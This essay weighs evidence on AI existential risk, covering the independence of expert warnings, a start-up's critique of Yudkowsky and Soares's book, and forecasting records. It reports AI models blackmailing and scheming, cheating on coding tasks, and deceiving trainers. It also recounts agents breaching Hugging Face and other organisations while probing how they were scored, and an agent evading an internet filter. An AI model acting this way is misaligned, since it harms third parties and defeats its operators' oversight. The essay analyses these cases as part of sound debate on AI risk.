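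The number of people who give warnings also matters, to the extent that they reached their views separately. Suppose five witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and a listener starts out 10% confident in their claim. If the witnesses are independent, the ratios multiply to 32, and the listener's confidence should rise to 18% after the first witness and 78% after the fifth. If the other four only repeat the first, it should stay at 18%. Most real groups are somewhere between these cases. If each of the four has checked the first witness's claim a little, and so adds a ratio of 1.2, the listener's confidence should rise to about 32%.

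Because Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked together on safety at OpenAI, their agreement about AI risk is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject after long careers outside the safety community, so their concern is stronger evidence, although both had heard the community's arguments before they spoke out. A thousand people who sign an open letter may each have judged the question separately, or most may be trusting the judgement of a few.

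Optimists' assurances should be assessed the same way. Suppose investors were 90% likely to call AI safe if it was safe and 30% likely if it was dangerous. A listener who initially put the probability of danger at 10% should lower it to 3.6% after hearing them call it safe. If the investors' financial interest makes them 90% likely to call AI safe whether or not it is, the listener should return to 10%. Going higher would mistakenly treat the investors' self-interest as evidence that AI will kill people.

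If a listener starts with a 10% estimate of danger and hears five independent optimists, each of whom halves the odds, the estimate falls to about 0.35%. If four of the optimists had only read the first one's manifesto, it should fall only to 5.3%. Venture capitalists invest in one another's deals and share one another's posts, so they probably repeat one another at least as much as safety researchers do. Likewise, an academic who dismisses AI as hype in a department where everyone else does too adds little evidence beyond what the first colleague offered.

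A listener who completely discounts all three camps has only a starting estimate and doesn't know whether it is accurate. To do better, the listener needs evidence that would look the same whoever presented it.

### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, say the pessimists have no such evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is their response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the founders consider the closest thing to a standard statement of the pessimists' case. They open by noting that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They have an obvious motive to reject the book, but their motive, like anyone else's, doesn't settle whether they are right.

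Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give an AI preferences that are very different from human ones and that nobody can predict. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" people to survive and reproduce, yet people came to love ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book supports this with parables. Its main chapter on the subject includes a conversation between two aliens and a story about a fictional AI company, but almost no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, because a theory that makes predictions only about future ones can't be tested in time. They don't ask for proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists.

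An online appendix to the book does list real cases, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail and scheming, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are very human, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way.

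Barnett and colleagues are most persuasive on how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret good behaviour. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very little evidence about its real motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, it's reasonable to think the co-worker is being kind.

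They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which don't record what the animal learns during its life. AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues deny that people will get only one attempt at making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas, and a time after, when the ideas must work. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They compare AI in that period to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Engineers would see and correct problems during this period, as they did when language models became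 more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Readers answered them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had reposted the essay. The best reply is that some dangers depend on abilities that current systems lack. One reader pointed out that a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, so a sufficiently capable AI could think of one too. If weaker systems don't deceive their trainers because they can't, that doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe. This argument can be sound before anyone observes an AI deceiving its trainers.

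The reply also exposes a weakness in the story about cookies. People know from experience that colleagues almost never poison each other, but they have no comparable experience with machines more capable than themselves. A closer comparison might be an office that had fired everyone who ever seemed unfriendly. The remaining staff would all seem kind, but their cookies would be weaker evidence that they were.

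Another reader challenged the claim about training. Engineers can adjust every connection in a network, but this doesn't give them fine control over it, because they don't know which connections produce which motives. They choose a fairly simple measure of success and let an automatic process adjust the connections, and an animal's genes could easily encode both the measure and the process.

A third participant in the discussion thought Barnett and colleagues had attacked an unnecessary part of the case. A superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so an AI could be dangerous without having alien preferences. That may well be a better argument, but another participant pointed out that it isn't the book's argument.

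Evidence can support a theory only if the opposite evidence would have counted against it. If pessimists would explain away a clean test result by saying that dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, they can't also count scheming by today's models as support for their theory. Suppose a listener thinks the pessimists' theory is 10% likely to be true. The theory makes it 80% likely that today's models will sometimes scheme, and the rival theory makes it 40% likely. Seeing a model scheme should raise the listener's confidence in the pessimists' theory to 18%, but if careful tests had found no scheming, it should have fallen to 3.6%.

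Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that blackmail is stronger evidence than friendliness. Companies train models to be friendly, so friendliness is unsurprising on either theory, while blackmail is surprising because nobody asked for it. That would justify giving friendliness less weight, but not ignoring it, particularly when models have been friendly across millions of conversations in situations that never came up in training.

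Calling the whole pessimistic case about AI risk "unfalsifiable" is too strong, although the word fits the way some people defend it. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, but researchers can test many of the steps that would lead to it. They can check whether AI systems seek access they weren't given, whether training removes this behaviour or teaches models to hide it, and whether operators notice in time.

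Barnett and colleagues' theory also needs a test. If every failure that people survive and repair counts as proof that engineers can fix problems as they arise, then only a catastrophe could count against the theory. They could make it testable by saying in advance which failures would worry them, such as one that kept returning after engineers had fixed it, or one that the operators discovered only after it had harmed somebody else.

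### Comparing predictions with events

A theory deserves credit for a successful prediction only if rival theories didn't make it too. In the discussion of the Mechanize essay, one participant recalled someone crediting MIRI with having foreseen how modern models misbehave, and objected that engineers had noticed the same thing before MIRI existed. In 1998, for example, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. People who worked on such systems already expected them to exploit badly designed rewards, so later examples give little reason to prefer MIRI's theory to ordinary engineering knowledge.

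The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more useful test. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and predicted that the most plausible dangers would resemble known ones such as reward hacking. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That same month, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

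The agents gained unauthorised access in pursuit of another goal, as MIRI's theory implies. But METR, which investigated the attack, said that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The attack therefore looks like reward hacking on a much larger scale, which Barnett and colleagues could say they expected. Andreessen's assurance that people would own and control AI "like any other" technology fits the attack least well, because OpenAI owned the agents but did not control them for several days.

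The timing fits poorly with the expectation that engineers will correct problems quickly. The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. People did discover and contain the problem, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but the victim noticed it before the developer did. In September another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training, which suggests the first repairs were incomplete, although this time the company stopped the affected training run.

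Suppose events like these were 90% likely by now if AI threatens human survival, and 50% likely if it causes only ordinary accidents that people can repair. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which raises an estimate of 10% to about 17%. Someone who had thought such attacks impossible unless AI posed a serious danger should raise their estimate much more. The attacks show that current agents can do real harm that nobody requested and that their operators can miss it, but not that the agents have lasting goals of their own, could resist a determined effort to stop them, or could kill anyone.

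A randomised trial published in 2026 gave evidence against many pessimists' warning that chatbots would help untrained people make biological weapons. Some novices could use AI models for laboratory work in biology, while others had only the internet. On the primary outcome, the main measure the researchers had fixed in advance, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

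Pessimists who expected a large and immediate effect should lower their estimates, and it would be unfair to praise them for Hugging Face but ignore this result. But the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, and a trial of ordinary size can miss a moderate benefit. It neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's June 2026 claim that its newer Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Because the trial was about people misusing AI, it also has almost no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

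Forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast, at least on tests that a computer can take. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median date for an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among subject experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in December 2024. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

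Some people inside the industry have made the opposite mistake. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Fourteen months after Amodei's forecast, Anthropic had still not reported reaching 90%, even though it has better access to Claude than anyone else. Altman has admitted that his intuitions about a jobs apocalypse were wrong. Both men seem to have been nearly right about what the technology could do but too confident about how quickly workplaces would change. Jasmine Sun suspected her sources of the same error.

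A commenter in the argument over Eliot's chapter pointed out that faster progress can make a catastrophe by a given date more likely without changing how dangerous AGI would be. Winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show whether a system will do what people want.

Accelerationists also expected fast progress, so the test results don't show whether their story or MIRI's is right. The results are mainly evidence against critics who said that AI was much less capable than either camp claimed. Those critics have better evidence on jobs, where the predicted collapse has not happened.

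Barnett and colleagues rightly point out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for many years without anticipating language models, or that systems this capable would usually be so easy to make friendly. This is a good reason to give less weight to their confidence about what comes next. It matters less to the argument about seeking power, which never depended on a particular kind of machine, but it is also hard to use such a general argument to explain why the danger should arrive with language models.

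The optimists' predictions are harder to check because they set fewer deadlines. In August 2025, eleven months before the Hugging Face attack, David Sacks announced that the doomer narratives "were wrong", but he couldn't have known that about events that hadn't happened yet. Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance without saying when it will come or how much of it would have to reach ordinary people. If AI had made nobody richer by 2040, its supporters could still say that regulators had held it back.
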